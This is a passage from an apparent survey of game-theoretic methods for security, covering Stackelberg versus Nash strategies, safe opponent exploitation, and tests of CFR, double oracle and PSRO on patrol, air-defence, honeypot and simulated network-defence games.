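If both choose at the same time, the leader should play Top, which earns her 1 more than Bottom in either column. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the only Nash equilibrium gives each player 1.

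Now suppose the leader can bind herself to Bottom and show that she has done so. The follower prefers Right, and she gets 2. She does better still by committing to Top with probability *x* and Bottom with probability 1 − *x*. The follower then earns *x* from Left and 1 − *x* from Right, so he is willing to play Right as long as *x* is no more than 1/2. The leader's payoff when he does is

3*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + *x*

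She wants *x* as large as possible, and at 1/2 she gets 2.5. The follower is then indifferent, and the calculation assumes he breaks the tie in her favour. She can avoid relying on this by playing Top 49% of the time, which makes him strictly prefer Right and still earns her 2.49.

The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower has chosen Right, the leader would rather play Top and take 3. A follower who expects this goes Left, so an announcement alone does not help the leader. The usual reason for thinking that security forces can commit, given in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer 2016), is that a defender can build a reputation for playing a particular mixed strategy. That seems plausible for a police force that patrols the same terminals every day, but less so for a company whose defences an intruder probes once.

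In zero-sum games commitment neither helps nor hurts, because the best strategy to commit to is the maximin strategy. The guard with two targets can publish the three-in-four odds without losing anything, but can't safely reveal tonight's post. An attacker who can see where the guard is standing goes to the other target. The attacker gains 1 on the three nights in four when the guard is at A and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5. Against such an attacker, the guard should always stay at A and lose 1. A network defender who randomises which machines to inspect has the same problem if the intruder can read the inspection schedule.

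A defender often cannot tell whether the attacker has been watching her. She may then have to choose between a Stackelberg strategy, which assumes that he has, and a Nash strategy, which assumes that he has not. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if the attacker strikes only one target and any guard or patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. In that case she can use a Stackelberg strategy whether or not he has been watching. If the guards are also interchangeable and each covers any single target, her strategy is unique apart from one borderline case.

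Airport checkpoints, which cover one place each, meet the condition, but air marshals do not because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. He could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but only if he committed to not intervening in a hijacking and the hijackers believed him.

The choice between a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy matters when the condition fails. Korzhyk and colleagues constructed a game with four targets and one patrol, which can cover the first two targets or the last two, but never a single target. The defender much prefers an attack on the first target to one on the second, as a company might prefer intruders to enter a decoy server. Her Stackelberg strategy splits the patrol evenly between the two pairs, which keeps the first target attractive to the attacker and gives her a payoff of 9.5. Her Nash strategy always covers the first pair, so the attacker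 turns to the second target and her payoff is −2.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. For each of many settings, the same researchers generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. With one attack per game, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of possible patrols grew. Random payoffs may not resemble those of a real airport, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

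### Several attacks or several attackers

In the same experiments, however, the Stackelberg strategy often was not a Nash strategy when the attacker could strike two targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues explain why with the example of a target that the defender badly wants to keep safe but can do little to protect once an attack begins. Covering that target makes sense only if the attacker sees that it is covered and attacks somewhere else.

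In their example, the defender loses 11 if the sensitive target is attacked, or 10 if she has covered it. For each of two lesser targets, she loses 3 if it is attacked uncovered and nothing if it is covered. The Stackelberg strategy covers the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, so the attacker strikes the two lesser targets and her average loss is 5. The Nash strategy never covers the sensitive target, and her average loss is 12.5.

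A defender who is unsure whether the attacker watches can compare the losses from guessing wrong. If she assumes that he watches but he strikes as in the Nash equilibrium, she loses about 12.8, only 0.3 more than necessary. If she assumes that he does not watch but he does, she loses 12.5 when she could have lost 5. The Stackelberg strategy is therefore the safer choice here, although other payoffs could reverse this. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr developed an algorithm to solve a game in which the attacker has a set probability of being able to observe the defender's strategy, but someone has to estimate that probability.

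When a defender faces two or more separate attackers, playing her part of a Nash equilibrium gives her no protection if two of them change their strategies together, as members of a fraud ring do. Even approximating such an equilibrium is computationally hard in a three-player zero-sum game, according to *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022). The defender can recover the minimax guarantee by treating all her opponents as a single player who coordinates perfectly, but she will then spend resources guarding against conspiracies that the actual opponents could never organise.

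### Wrong payoffs

Misjudging the value of B, the lesser target, can also increase the guard's losses. Suppose B is really worth 2, but the guard covers A three times in four because the model values B at 1. The attacker strikes B and gains 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 on average. With the right value, the guard would have solved 3(1 − *p*) = 2*p*, covered A with probability 0.6 and lost 1.2 on average.

| True value of B | Loss if the guard covers A 3/4 of the time | Best probability of covering A | Loss with the best plan |
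|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

When B is worth 2, the guard's side loses 1.5, twice the 0.75 it expected. Most of the increase was unavoidable because a more valuable target makes the problem harder, but 0.3 of it comes from the wrong odds. In general, if no payoff is off by more than δ, the plan loses at most 2δ more than the best one. This bound becomes important when payoffs come from simulations. The false sense of security can be a bigger problem than the wrong odds. The solver checks the strategy only against the game it was given, so it reports a loss of 0.75 and an exploitability of zero in every row of the table.

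Both the Nash and the Stackelberg strategies in a general-sum security game depend on the attacker's payoffs, which are harder to find out than the defender's. An organisation can at least ask its own staff what a breach would cost. Korzhyk and colleagues cite several risk analysts who emphasise that terrorist groups differ in their aims and that these aims are not simply the reverse of the defender's. One of them, Vicki Bier, observed in 2007 that an attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender.

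Korzhyk and colleagues concede that treating both sides' payoffs as common knowledge is "at best an approximation of the truth". They defend the Stackelberg model on the grounds that it assumes less. The defender must know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only has to observe the defender's probabilities and pick his best target. In the Nash model he would also have to know the defender's payoffs, an assumption they find much harder to justify. This is a good defence as far as the attacker's knowledge goes, but the defender still has to estimate the attacker's payoffs.

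The defender can model her uncertainty about the attacker as a *Bayesian game*, in which she assigns a probability to each of several attacker types with different payoffs. When Korzhyk and colleagues wrote, exact algorithms for such games were practical only for small security problems, and the probabilities are guesses. It is simpler to return to the maximin strategy, which uses only the defender's own losses.

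### Attacks that are not in the model

Leaving a target out of the model can do more harm than getting a number wrong. Suppose the site has a third target, C, worth 2, that the model omits. The guard never covers it, so an attacker who knows about it gains 2 every time. With C in the model, the guard would have covered A 60% of the time and C 40%, for an average loss of 1.2. B would have needed no cover, because even unguarded it offers the attacker only 1.

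Poker programs face a mild version of this problem when an opponent bets an amount missing from the program's abstraction. Brown and Sandholm had Libratus solve the rest of the hand again with the actual bet included, which worked significantly better than treating it as the nearest bet in the abstraction. But the bet was visible, and the rules of poker determined what could follow. An intruder who uses an unknown flaw in a company's software may leave no visible trace, and the defender does not know what the flaw lets the intruder do next.

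A *hypergame* models a contest in which the two sides believe they are playing different games. In *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to defenders who keep changing a system's configuration to confuse attackers. In their model, the attacker has only a rough idea of the configuration, while the defender knows the true configuration and how likely the attacker is to hold each possible belief about it. They looked for equilibria in which each side's behaviour matches what the other expects, so that neither has reason to suspect that its picture is wrong. Their main result is that the defender's best commitment leads to such an equilibrium if a particular set of linear equations has a solution. They also showed that the defender's strategy can tolerate a small error in her estimate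 of what the attacker believes.

This is useful for planning deception, but in Zhang and colleagues' model the defender knows more than the attacker. With an unknown attack, the attacker knows more, and the defender cannot assign a probability to an attack she has not thought of.

Regret minimisation offers limited help during the contest itself if the defender can bear the early losses. Beaglehole and colleagues explain that a no-regret learner loses not much more in total than the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have lost, even against an opponent who adapts. The defender must be able to work out after each round how much she would have lost with each of her own options, but she does not need a list of the attacker's moves. If covering C is one of her options, she will learn to cover it after enough successful attacks there. If it is not, the guarantee only compares her losses with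 those of other plans that also leave C open.

### The price of caution

Many attackers, however, are less capable than the model assumes, and against them the equilibrium strategy can lose more than necessary. If the attacker strikes A every night out of habit, a guard who follows the equilibrium strategy still loses 0.75 on average, while one who always stands at A loses nothing.

If the attacker strikes A with probability *r*, permanent cover of A loses 1 − *r*, while the equilibrium plan loses 0.75 whatever *r* is. Permanent cover is therefore better whenever the attacker chooses A more than a quarter of the time, so even a weak habit is enough. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, call equilibrium play "overly conservative" against opponents of limited rationality for this reason. Davis (2015), in a master's thesis on games like poker, points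 to extensive evidence that a strategy's exploitability can be a poor guide to how well it does against actual opponents.

An alternative to playing an equilibrium strategy is to model the opponent and play the best response to that model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested this in limit hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). They recorded the play of seven poker programs, built a statistical model of each and computed a strategy to beat it. Then they played each counter-strategy against all seven programs and against CFR5, an approximate equilibrium strategy.

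Each counter-strategy beat its target, sometimes by a wide margin. The one aimed at a weak program called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand against it, while CFR5 won only 93. The counter-strategies mostly lost to the other programs, and the six trained on other programs all lost even to A60. Averaged over all opponents, the best of the seven won 3 thousandths per hand and the worst lost 148, while CFR5 won 56 and did not lose to any opponent.

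Small errors in the model of the opponent reduced a counter-strategy's winnings. Two of the programs came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. A counter-strategy designed for one still beat the other, but won about 30% less than the counter-strategy designed for that other program. Intruders who change their tools between attacks probably change more from one attack to the next than these two programs differed from each other.

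### Profiting from habits safely

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise, the *restricted Nash response*. They modify the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and may play freely otherwise, and then solve for an equilibrium. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1. They proved that for any *p* above 0, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable does better against the model. CFR can solve the modified game, and computing each poker response took less than a day on one processor.

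The guard's options against an attacker who seems always to strike A show what is on offer:

| Probability of covering A | Average loss if the habit holds | Average loss if he switches to the better target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every 0.01 of extra risk saves 0.03 if the habit holds. Because this rate is constant, the restricted Nash response jumps from one end of the table to the other when *p* passes 1/4. A guard who wants something in between has to decide directly how much extra risk to accept. In poker, which has many more decisions, the rate varies. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a small part of the profit against the model made the strategy much less exploitable. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý have since adapted the approach to games so large that a program can look only a few moves ahead, in *Continual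 Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*.

Few defenders can study an attacker as thoroughly as Johanson and colleagues studied poker programs. They typically used five million hands to model each program, and found that one million could still give reasonable results. They also chose the opponent each program faced during those hands, so that its play would reveal as much as possible. A bank may have records of millions of card transactions, but hardly any organisation has recorded a million attacks by the same intruder.

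A player using a restricted Nash response takes some risk in return for profit. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked when a player in a repeated zero-sum game can profit from an opponent's weaknesses and still be sure of the game's value on average. Their answer depends on what they call gifts, mistakes that reduce the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. After receiving a gift, a player can safely risk up to the amount the opponent lost through it.

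The two-target game has no gifts, because both targets earn the attacker the same against the equilibrium strategy. He therefore loses nothing by habitually striking A. He can do this for a month, wait for the guard to settle at A, and then hit B for a gain of 1. The guard can't exploit the habit without running this risk.

If there is also a storeroom worth 0.5 to the attacker, the equilibrium strategy leaves it unguarded, because even a certain 0.5 is less than the 0.75 he can expect elsewhere. If he strikes it anyway, the guard's side loses 0.5 instead of 0.75 and is 0.25 ahead. The next night the guard can stand at A throughout, which limits that night's loss to 1. The total loss over the two nights is then at most 1.5, the same as equilibrium play would have lost on average against a competent attacker, and it is only 0.5 if the attacker goes to A on the second night.

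This reasoning assumes an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for a large game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in a later paper also called *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, relax the standard so that a player who adapts must never do worse than the worst case of the approximate strategy she started with. They tested their algorithms on simplified forms of poker. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, also argue that the traditional standard is too strict, since strategies for large games are exploitable before any adaptation begins. They warn that existing methods are often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive opponents.

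General-sum games need another adjustment, because an opponent's mistake may hurt both sides. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* gives a method for choosing a strategy based on how confident a player is in a prediction and how much risk she will tolerate. For a security team, risk tolerance depends on how much damage the organisation decides it can bear. Confidence depends on how regular attackers' behaviour is, including whether they make the partly random errors that the quantal response model describes.

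## Tests of poker algorithms on model security games

A year after Bowling's group solved limit hold'em, he and two colleagues at the University of Alberta wrote in *Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Sequential Security Games* (Lisý, Davis and Bowling, 2016) that there had "not been any transfer of these results" to real security problems. They and a few later researchers ran CFR on security games in which every move, probability and payoff was specified. These tests measure how long an algorithm takes and how exploitable its answer is within the specified game. They involve no real attackers, so they don't show whether the game describes a real patrol or network.

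### A patroller who forgets her route

Lisý and colleagues chose a class of zero-sum games in which each player moves through a private chart of situations, such as "at the north gate at 2.10 a.m." The chart lists the moves available in each situation and the probability of each outcome. It has no loops, because time only moves forward. Neither player sees where the other is. Earlier models of ticket inspection, border patrols and road security belong to this class.

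The payoff must be a sum over separate encounters:

*u* = Σ δ₁(*s*₁, *a*₁) × δ₂(*s*₂, *a*₂) × *U*(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂, *a*₂)

Here δ₁(*s*₁, *a*₁) is the probability that the first player reaches situation *s*₁ and takes action *a*₁, δ₂ is the same for the second player, and *U* is the first player's payoff from that pair of actions. Suppose a patroller is at a crossing at a given minute with probability 0.2, an evader is there at the same time with probability 0.1, and a meeting is worth 1 to the patroller. That crossing then adds 0.02 to the patroller's expected payoff.

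In such a game, the patroller does not need to remember how she reached the north gate, because what she has already earned cannot change and the moves and payoffs ahead of her are the same for every route. In other games, forgetting often makes the game much harder to solve, and some games have no equilibrium at all if players randomise separately at each decision. Lisý and colleagues proved that in their class of games a player gains nothing by remembering her path, and that CFR still converges to an equilibrium.

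This saves a lot of computation. On the largest grid tested, the patroller could move in up to eight directions or stay put at each of 28 steps, which allows up to about 5 × 10²⁶ routes, but the two players' charts contain only 5,041 and 6,118 situations.

The proof requires that the patroller learn nothing about the evader during the game. A real guard who finds a cut fence will change her route, and a poker player learns a little from every bet. Lisý and colleagues' class of games excludes this kind of inference, which accounts for much of the difficulty of poker. A rule such as "visit every gate once a night" is also hard to represent in this class, because the description of each situation would have to include the gates already visited, which would multiply the number of situations.

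To update the patroller's strategy, their version of CFR+ first works forward through the evader's chart to calculate how likely he is to reach each situation under his current strategy. It then works backward through the patroller's chart from the last step. Each action's value is its payoff against the evader's likely positions plus the value of the situations it leads to. The algorithm then applies the usual CFR+ update, keeping one regret total for each action in each situation, however many routes lead there.

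### A patrolled grid and a train line

Lisý and colleagues took their first test game from earlier research on border patrols. An evader crosses a rectangular grid from left to right, losing 1 each time he meets the patroller and 0.02 for each move. The patroller starts at her base and loses 20 if she is not back there when time runs out. Each player's moves fail one time in ten. Each player's penalties count as the other's gains so that the game is zero-sum. The patroller therefore gains when the evader takes a longer route, which would probably not matter to a real border force.

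In the second game, a ticket inspector works a three-hour shift on one train line. She checks five passengers a minute and can ride in either direction, check passengers on board, or spend 15 minutes checking people at a station. A ticket costs $1.50 and the fine is $100, so a passenger who wants to spend as little as possible buys a ticket only if his chance of meeting the inspector is above 1.5%. The inspector therefore has to spread that small risk over as many journeys as possible.

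An earlier model of this problem used real data from the Los Angeles metro and scheduled several patrols. Lisý and colleagues scheduled a single patrol and generated their timetables and passenger numbers artificially so that they could vary the size of the game. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much fare revenue a real railway would recover.

### CFR+ against linear programming and double oracle

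Security researchers already had two good ways to solve such games. One is to write all the conditions for an equilibrium as a linear program and solve them together. The other, *double oracle*, starts with a few strategies for each side, solves that small game, adds each side's best response to the other's strategy in that solution, and repeats until neither side can do better by adding a strategy.

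The guard from the earlier example illustrates double oracle. Targets A and B are worth 3 and 1, and a storeroom is worth 0.5. Suppose the algorithm starts with the guard at A and an attacker who strikes A. The attacker's best response is to strike B, so the algorithm adds B to his options. The guard's best response is then to stand at B, so the algorithm adds that to the guard's options. With both targets available to both sides, the guard covers A three times in four, which holds the attacker to 0.75. The storeroom would give him only 0.5, so the algorithm stops without adding it. Double oracle works well when the equilibrium uses only a small share of the possible strategies.

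Lisý and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach a given precision, defined as the total amount the two players could still gain by switching strategies. On the largest grid, CFR+ reached a precision of 0.01 in 119 minutes, while double oracle took almost ten hours. In two hours, double oracle could reach that precision only on a grid with about a third as many situations. The linear program could not solve the larger grids within 30 hours.

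On the train line, linear programming was always faster than double oracle. In the largest game, with 30 stations and about 30,000 passengers, linear programming took almost 226 minutes, while CFR+ reached a precision of 0.01 in 74 minutes. CFR+ was about five times faster than the next-fastest method on the grid and about three times faster on the train line.

Double oracle did better than CFR+ on the grid at very high precision, even in the smallest game. It improves slowly at first and then very quickly once it has found the important strategies, while CFR+ needs more and more rounds for each further gain. Lisý and colleagues argued that this advantage hardly matters in practice. In the train game, a precision of 0.01 cents per passenger amounts to $3 over the shift, which is surely much less than the error in any estimate of passenger numbers. They also suggested combining the methods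 by using CFR+ to solve the small games inside double oracle.

In both test games, CFR+'s current strategy converged, as did its average, whereas in the two-target example the guard's and attacker's current strategies never settled. On the train line, the current strategy converged faster than the average. A program could then save memory by not storing the average, although no theorem guarantees that the current strategy will converge.

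Planners often have requirements that are hard to express as payoffs. The penalty of 20 for a patroller who fails to return to base is an example, since nobody knows the right figure. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) describes a version of CFR that handles such requirements as limits on the strategy. On a grid ten squares wide, this version reached high precision in less than a tenth of the time a linear program took. Double oracle is less suitable because the best response within the limits may be a mixed strategy, and finding it can be almost as hard as solving the whole game.

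### Joint cyber and air defence

The second substantial test came from the US Air Force Institute of Technology. In *Counterfactual regret minimization for integrated cyber and air defense resource allocation*, Keith and Ahner (2021) modelled an attacker who hacks air defence systems before striking the cities they protect. They reported that CFR cut computing time by 95% compared with a linear program and produced strategies less than 3% worse than the optimum.

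*Operational Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Keith, 2019), the dissertation in which this work began, describes the basic version of the game, in which six air defence systems protect ten cities. Chance determines which four systems the attacker can hack and which four the defender's cyber teams can protect. The attacker hacks two systems, and sensors detect each intrusion with probability 0.8. The defender then assigns two teams, and the attacker strikes three cities. This game is closer to poker than the patrol games are, because the defender has to infer what the attacker has done from incomplete sensor reports.

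Before the linear program can run, somebody has to calculate the payoff for every combination of the two sides' plans. CFR calculates payoffs as it needs them. Keith's timings show that this accounts for most of the difference:

| Cities | Calculating all payoffs | Solving the linear program | CFR | Shortfall of CFR's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 minutes | 16 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.71% |
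| 9 | 32 minutes | 36 seconds | 258 seconds | 0.17% |
| 11 | 2.4 hours | 64 seconds | 367 seconds | 0.39% |
| 13 | 8.4 hours | 108 seconds | 601 seconds | 0.37% |
| 15 | unfinished after 12 hours | – | 601 seconds | unknown |

With the payoffs already available, the linear program was faster in five of the seven sizes that both methods solved. Unlike the linear program, CFR can handle games with too many payoffs to list. But Keith could not calculate how exploitable CFR's strategies were in those games, because that calculation used the list of payoffs.

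How much precision a planner needs depends on the decision. Keith estimated that if the city values stand for millions of people, every ten-point rise in the probability of detecting a cyber attack would save about 2,000 lives. On the same scale, a shortfall of 0.5%, which CFR reached in under five minutes, corresponds to about 6,300 lives. A strategy good enough for assigning the cyber teams may therefore be too rough for deciding whether to buy better sensors.

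Keith also tested strategies designed to profit from a poor attacker, one who nearly always takes the first action on his list. A linear program that allowed for some error in the defender's prediction did 1.63% better than the equilibrium strategy against this attacker, and risked only 0.15% against a perfect one. The best CFR version gained 1.49% but risked 2.90%. These modest gains may be overstated, because Keith drew the simulated attackers from the same distribution he used to set the defender's margin of error. A real defender would have to estimate that distribution.

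### Teams of pursuers and a radar

Security forces usually have more than one guard, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of guards. Eight guards with ten options each have 10⁸ joint actions at every decision, too many for ordinary CFR to store. *CFR-MIX* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave each guard a separate strategy and trained a neural network to estimate regrets for each guard's own actions. The network multiplies these estimates to approximate the regret for a joint action.

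This greatly reduces the amount of computation, but it rules out some kinds of teamwork. Suppose it takes two guards to stop an intruder, who can enter by either of two doors. If the guards toss one coin to choose a door and both go there, they stop him half the time. If each tosses a separate coin, both are at his door only a quarter of the time, and no other pair of independent strategies can guarantee more. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a team may do worse under this restriction, but argue that in very large games a good restricted strategy is more useful than an ideal one that can't be computed.

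CFR-MIX was tested on a bidding card game and on a pursuit game in which officers try to catch a fugitive before he reaches an exit. A tracking device always shows the officers his position, which makes their task easier than most police work. CFR-MIX beat earlier neural versions of CFR in both games. With the largest teams of pursuers, it had not converged when time ran out, although its strategy was still improving on the random one it started with.

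Li, Han and colleagues (2022) applied Deep CFR, a neural version of CFR, to electronic warfare in *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-Jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar*. They simulated a game of only four pulses between a radar that keeps changing frequency and a jammer that tries to block it. Deep CFR approached equilibrium faster than two reinforcement learning methods, but its results against radars that followed fixed patterns were mixed. When the radar never repeated a frequency within a pulse, it had an 89% chance of detecting its target against a jammer trained with Deep CFR, and 68% against one trained with ordinary deep Q-learning. When the radar used a single frequency for each pulse, Deep CFR was the better jammer, holding detection to 78%, compared with 87% for deep Q-learning.

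### Honeypots and attack graphs

All these games are zero-sum, but many problems in network defence are not. In *Approximate Solutions for Attack Graph Games with Imperfect Information* (2015), Durkota, Lisý and colleagues studied where to place *honeypots*, fake machines or services that distract intruders and raise an alarm. They described the intruder's options with an *attack graph*, which lists each possible step with its prerequisites, cost and chance of success. Software can build such a graph from a scan of the network and a database of known vulnerabilities.

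Chance first selects a network, and the defender then adds honeypots. The attacker sees how many machines of each type there are, but not which are real. When the attacker captures a machine, he gains its value and the defender loses the same amount, but only the defender pays for honeypots and only the attacker pays for the attack. In one example, the attacker spends 12 to capture a machine worth 40, and the defender has spent 1 on a honeypot. The attacker's net gain is 28 and the defender's total loss is 41, so the game is general-sum.

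CFR's guarantee does not cover such a game. Durkota and colleagues looked for the defender's best commitment, a Stackelberg strategy, but this is also very hard to compute exactly, so they tried several approximations, including four that changed the payoffs to make the game zero-sum. In a case study with 15 possible networks, no strategy could reduce the defender's average loss below 643. Their best method, a linear program, gave a loss of 645 in about three seconds. The best zero-sum version gave 656 in half that time, and a method that kept the original payoffs took 100 minutes to reach 654. Pretending that the attacker could tell honeypots from real machines gave the worst result, 699.

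The best strategy included something like a bluff. In one network, with three databases, one workstation and one server, the defender always adds a fake workstation and a fake server. In another, with two databases, two workstations and one server, she bluffs 3.7% of the time by adding a fake database and a fake server, which makes the two networks look identical. An attacker who sees this combination can no longer be sure that half the workstations are fake, so he prefers to reach the databases through a workstation and leaves the server alone. This reduces the defender's expected loss in the first network from 600 to 538.

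The zero-sum approximation worked less well when the two sides' private costs were large or the network had a simple structure. In the case study, using it made the defender's result about 2% worse. Wrong estimates could have a larger effect. Errors of up to 20 percentage points in her estimates of the attacker's chances of success made her strategy about 25% worse than one based on the true figures, while errors of up to 20% in the attacker's costs or the machines' values made it only about 5% worse. A security team might therefore gain more from better data on which attacks succeed than from a better algorithm.

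### Work since 2025

Few if any security papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to use CFR, though many face the same difficulties. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) also studies honeypots, but places them on the connections along an attacker's path through a network that keeps changing. A defender who can put up to five honeypots on 100 connections has about 79 million options, and recomputing an equilibrium after every change takes too long, so the paper fine-tunes language models for the task. Its game is zero-sum because it counts the attacker's expenses as the defender's gain, as did the best of the zero-sum versions tested by Durkota and colleagues. Durkota and colleagues found that this encourages a defender to place honeypots merely to make attacks expensive.

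*Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) describes a patrol drone that hides its battery level from an attacker. When both sides learned separately by deep Q-learning, their strategies cycled and the defender's play gradually collapsed. A method that averages strategies over time, as CFR does, produced stable strategies.

Many cybersecurity researchers have used the double oracle method or its reinforcement learning form, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). *CyGym* (2025) uses a double oracle method designed for defenders who can act on any subset of a network's machines. *PoolFlip* (2025) describes the use of PSRO in cybersecurity as still at an early stage. These methods suit games whose payoffs can only be obtained from a simulator.

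Each payoff then takes computing time, which worsens Keith's problem of listing them all. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) run the simulator mainly for the payoffs that the equilibrium depends on and train a model to predict the rest. On two simulated networks, their method found the least exploitable strategies when the simulation budget was small. They also proved a limit on the remaining error. This limit can be calculated from simulated payoffs alone, but it applies only to the game inside the simulator.

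## Tests in simulated and emulated computer networks

CFR needs a game whose moves and payoffs can be written down, and in practice nobody can do this for an office network. If a network has 20 machines and the defender can act on any set of them at each of 30 steps, she has 2²⁰ (about a million) choices per step and about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences. This count excludes the attacker's moves, the type of action and all random events. The payoffs are just as hard to list. For example, the payoff from resetting every machine once a week depends on how much work the staff lose, which infections the reset removes and what the intruder does next. The practical way to estimate it is to run a copy of the network many times.

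Some of these copies are *simulators*, programs that represent each machine by a few variables, such as its operating system and whether an intruder controls it. Others are *emulators*, which run real server software and real attack tools on virtual machines. Simulators run fast enough for training, while emulators more closely resemble a working network.

### The PSRO loop

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) avoids searching the full game tree by treating a complete plan of behaviour as a single move. Such a plan, or *policy*, is usually a neural network that takes in what one side can observe and outputs that side's next action.

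Suppose the defender starts with two policies and the attacker with two. The simulator plays each pair many times, and the program records the average damage:

| | Fast attack | Quiet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reset machines on a schedule | 6 | 3 |
| Reset machines after an alert | 2 | 5 |

Next, the program solves this small game. If the defender uses the schedule with probability *p*, the fast attack does 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) damage on average and the quiet attack does 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 1/2, where the average damage is 4. The same calculation for the attacker gives a probability of 1/3 for the fast attack.

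The program then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each side. It trains the new defence against an attacker who is fast one time in three, and the new attack against a defender who uses each of her policies half the time. Suppose the new attack strikes just after each scheduled reset and does 4.8 damage on average. This is more than 4, so the program adds it to the attacker's list. If the defender also gains a new policy, the table grows to three by three, and the simulator must estimate five new payoffs. The loop stops when neither side's new policy improves on its current mixture.

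If every new policy were an exact best response, the loop would end at a Nash equilibrium of the full game. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, note that finding an exact best response in a large network is intractable, so they use the best policy that training finds. The loop may therefore stop because training missed a good attack, in which case the defence will look safer than it is.

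### CyGym and previously unknown vulnerabilities

The simulator in *CyGym* is designed for this loop. Its machines do jobs that the defender values, and she loses that work whenever she takes a machine offline. The attacker can probe neighbouring machines or launch exploits taken from the US government's public database of vulnerabilities. Both create network traffic that an anomaly detector may flag. The defender can scan, clean or upgrade machines, restore a saved copy of the network, or cut connections. The game is general-sum because only the defender values the work.

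A *zero-day* vulnerability is one that the defender does not yet know about. As the example of the omitted target C showed, an attack missing from the model can ruin an otherwise perfect strategy. CyGym models zero-days much like hidden cards in poker. Both sides know the probability of each possible exploit, but the attacker receives one at random and only he sees which. The defender looks for the policy with the best average result over all the exploits he might hold. She learns about his exploit once he uses it.

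This is a good model of a defender who suspects a flaw in one of her programs but does not know which. It still needs a list of possible exploits and a probability for each. *CyGym* suggests treating them all as equally likely when there is no better estimate, but the model can't represent an attack of a type missing from the list.

Lanier and Vorobeychik tested the solver on a case modelled on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has been breaking into US infrastructure since at least 2021. Their network had ten machines, and 40% of the active ones were already compromised at the start. With one zero-day in play, these were the defender's average payoffs against the equilibrium attacker:

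| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | −32 | 612 |
| Random actions | −73 | 645 |
| No defence | −108 | 954 |
| Scan every 7 days, full reset every 30 | −1,500 | 780 |

The equilibrium strategy did best, but the alternatives were weak. The fixed schedule did far worse than no defence, even though it reduced the attacker's payoff. Most of its loss therefore seems to come from the model's penalty for the defender's own actions. A security team would be unlikely to keep a schedule that did more harm than the attacks, so these results don't show that the equilibrium strategy would beat a competent team.

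The defender scanned less when work was assigned a higher value or defensive actions a higher cost, and in extreme cases she stopped defending altogether. She also scanned less in larger networks, where one scan covers a smaller share of the machines. These responses are sensible given the stated payoffs, but an organisation that misjudged the value of an hour of lost work could get a recommendation to leave its network undefended.

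### Choosing which payoffs to simulate

PSRO needs more computation as the payoff table grows. With 14 policies per side there are 196 pairs, and each needs several full runs of the simulator because the outcomes are partly random. Solving the table takes milliseconds, and training a new policy is a single limited job, so Lanier and colleagues tried to reduce the number of payoffs the simulator has to estimate.

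Many of the payoffs cannot affect the answer. To check that the defender has no reason to switch, an analyst needs to know how each of her policies does against the attacks that the equilibrium uses. To check the attacker, the analyst needs to know how each attack does against the defences that the equilibrium uses. A pair made up of an unused defence and an unused attack plays no part in either check. If the two sides have *n*₁ and *n*₂ policies and the equilibrium uses *s*₁ and *s*₂ of them, the number of payoffs that matter is

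*n*₁*s*₂ + *n*₂*s*₁ − *s*₁*s*₂

When each side has 21 policies and uses two of them, this is 80 of the 441 payoffs. The number rises to 360 when each side uses twelve, so far fewer payoffs can be skipped.

The difficulty is that nobody knows which policies the equilibrium uses until they have the payoffs. The method, *regret-weighted payoff sampling*, works this out gradually:

1. Three small neural networks learn from all the payoffs measured so far and predict the missing ones. The more their predictions for a payoff differ, the more uncertain it is.
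2. The program fills in the table 32 times with plausible values, solves each version, and averages the results to estimate how often each side uses each policy.
3. It gives each missing payoff a score, which is the estimated probability of the defence times that of the attack times the uncertainty.
4. It simulates the payoff with the highest score, or 15% of the time a random one, and later repeats the process with the new data.

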